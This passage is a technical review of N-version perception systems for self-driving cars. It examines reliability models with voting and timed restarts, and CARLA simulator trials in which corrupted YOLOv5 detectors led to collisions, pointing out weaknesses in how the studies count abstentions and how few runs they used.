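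If only correct outputs count, the two-member system drops to last place, with or without restarts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge in the later text that its lead does not hold if skipping is unsafe. They add that safety-critical systems usually limit how many outputs in a row they may skip. Their model has no such limit, so a pair that disagreed for a whole minute would count as reliable throughout.

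### Spare members for restarts

An earlier model from 2023 treats abstentions in the same way. Mendonça, Machida and Völp, in *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation*, take their group sizes from Byzantine agreement. If r members may be restarting at once, they require

n ≥ 3f + 2r + 1.

This extends the earlier argument about quorums. If f members may be silent and r are restarting, the system can rely on only n − f − r answers. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f − 2r members, and this overlap must exceed f to guarantee that it includes an uncompromised member. For f = 1 and r = 1, the system needs six members and four matching votes.

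However, the design has a trusted voter, so four members (2f + r + 1) are enough. While one restarts, the two healthy members among the other three can still outvote one attacker if both are right.

Mendonça and colleagues compared four members without timed restarts with six members with a restart every 600 seconds. They assumed that healthy members are wrong 8 percent of the time and compromised ones 50 percent. The modelled reliability was 0.823 with four members and 0.935 with six.

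This comparison changes the number of members and the use of restarts together, but the published functions make it possible to separate them. Six members without timed restarts would score about 0.76, lower than the four. In this model, takeovers are about twice as frequent as crashes, so without timed restarts either system spends about half of its time with every member compromised. The restarts therefore account for the whole gain. (One function also counts three ways for exactly three of four compromised members to be wrong, when there are four. Correcting the four-member functions lowers 0.823 to about 0.79, which strengthens the case for restarts.)

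The 0.935 counts abstentions as safe, so it is not the share of right outputs. The functions give the same reliability, 0.945, for six healthy members as for three healthy and three compromised ones. The compromised members answer at random, which makes four matching votes less likely, so the system abstains more often.

Reliability peaked at a restart interval of 400 to 450 seconds, although it varied by less than one point between 200 and 600 seconds. The six-member system lost its advantage when the average time to takeover was below 525 or above 6,000 seconds, or when compromised members were wrong less than 30 percent of the time.

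### Collisions with compromised detectors

In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test whether skipped outputs are safe. The members were small, medium and large versions of YOLOv5, a family of object detectors. The researchers compromised members by using a program to insert random weights into their networks. In one example, a damaged detector covered the picture with false boxes.

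Two detections matched if they had the same label and their boxes overlapped with a score above 0.8. If the voter produced no output, the car did not update its speed or acceleration. Each configuration drove the same single-lane route ten times.

| Working detectors | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 of 10 for each of three detectors |
| One compromised | 9 of 10 for each of three detectors |
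| Two healthy | 0 of 10 |
| One healthy, one compromised | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Two compromised | 9 of 10 |
| Three healthy | 0 of 10 |
| Two healthy, one compromised | 0 of 10 for each of two groups |
| One healthy, two compromised | 5 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Three compromised | 8 of 10 |

A group of three detectors masked one compromised member, but when the car used a pair with one compromised member, it crashed in 13 of 20 runs. The car started the route already moving and close behind another vehicle, and when the two detectors disagreed, it tended to keep going and hit that vehicle from behind. The traffic-sign model ranks the two configurations in the opposite order, with 94 percent for the mixed pair and 88 percent for the group of three. The tasks and the damage differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the reversal shows what can happen when a model counts every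 abstention as safe.

The mixed pairs crashed earlier than single compromised detectors, with first collisions at about frame 65 on average, compared with frames 89 to 119. With two of three members compromised, the first collisions came much later, around frames 272 and 335. Wen and colleagues suggest that this delay could give a car time to take evasive action, but the car would first need a way to detect that its perception was failing.

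The groups with one compromised member were also less varied than their size suggests, because each had a healthy small detector, a healthy medium detector and a damaged copy of one of them. The two healthy detectors agreed well enough to outvote the damaged one on this short route, but the test didn't measure how often both would miss the same vehicle in fog or heavy traffic.

### Restarts during the drive

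The 2025 study let the detectors fail while the car was driving. Wen and colleagues chose eight routes on four CARLA maps and drove each five times with timed restarts and five times without. A run lasted about 30 seconds, so they shortened the times to fit several takeovers into each run. On average, a detector became compromised after eight seconds and crashed 16 seconds later. A restart took half a second, and the timer started one every three seconds.

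None of the 40 runs with timed restarts had a collision, compared with 33 of 40 without them. In the runs without restarts, the car was in a collision for an average of 33.5 percent of the frames. Having no collisions in 40 runs is still compatible with a collision risk of up to about 7 percent per run.

Wen and colleagues tried longer intervals on one of the routes.

| Time between restarts | Runs with a collision | Frames in collision | First collision |
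|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0 of 5 | 0% | none |
| 5 seconds | 1 of 5 | 1.3% | frame 526 |
| 7 seconds | 2 of 5 | 8.9% | frame 246 |
| 9 seconds | 3 of 5 | 10.4% | frame 270 |
| No timed restarts | 4 of 5 | 9.7% | frame 299 |

They conclude that restarts also delay the first collision, from frame 287 to frame 347 on average. But 287 is the average for all eight routes, while 347 comes from this route alone and depends heavily on a single collision at frame 526. The first collision came earlier with restarts every seven or nine seconds than on the same route without timed restarts. Five runs per interval are too few to show whether restarts delay the first collision.

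The choice of which member to restart probably mattered as much as the interval. The system chooses at random in the traffic-sign model, but in the simulator it chose a compromised member with a probability of two thirds. If one of three members is compromised and the system restarts one every three seconds, random choice would take nine seconds on average to reach the compromised member, slightly longer than the average time to takeover. The simulator's rule would take 4.5 seconds.

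The same calculation roughly fits the results for longer intervals. With a restart every five seconds, the system reaches a compromised member after 7.5 seconds on average, just under the eight seconds to takeover. With restarts every seven and nine seconds, the averages are 10.5 and 13.5 seconds, so compromised members can accumulate.

To apply this rule, a real car would need some way to tell which members are compromised, and timed restarts are used because detection may fail. A record of disagreements might provide a useful guess, but only while most members are healthy.

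The experiment also had no single-detector control. Both groups of runs used three detectors, so the difference between them shows the benefit of restarts, not of voting. In the 2024 trials, a healthy detector alone had no collisions in 30 runs. A single detector restarted every three seconds would be blind for half a second each time, but every restart would reach the right detector. This setup might also have avoided most of the collisions.

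All three detectors came from the YOLOv5 family, and the simulated faults affected them one at a time. An exploit against their common software could compromise all three at once, faster than any schedule could restore them. The routes were short, and Wen and colleagues note that the tests did not fully cover changing traffic or surroundings. They also did not measure computing power or energy use.

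Two measures from the same laboratory could show how far related detectors share blind spots, which collision counts don't show. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* defines *coverage* as the average share of objects in each picture that at least one detector handles correctly, and *certainty* as the average share that all of them handle correctly. False detections count as objects that a detector got wrong. Suppose two detectors process a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage is then two thirds and certainty is one third.

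According to the study, the reliability of any voting rule must lie between these two values. If coverage is low, the detectors share too many mistakes for a better rule to help, and restarting healthy detectors from the same clean copies would not correct them.
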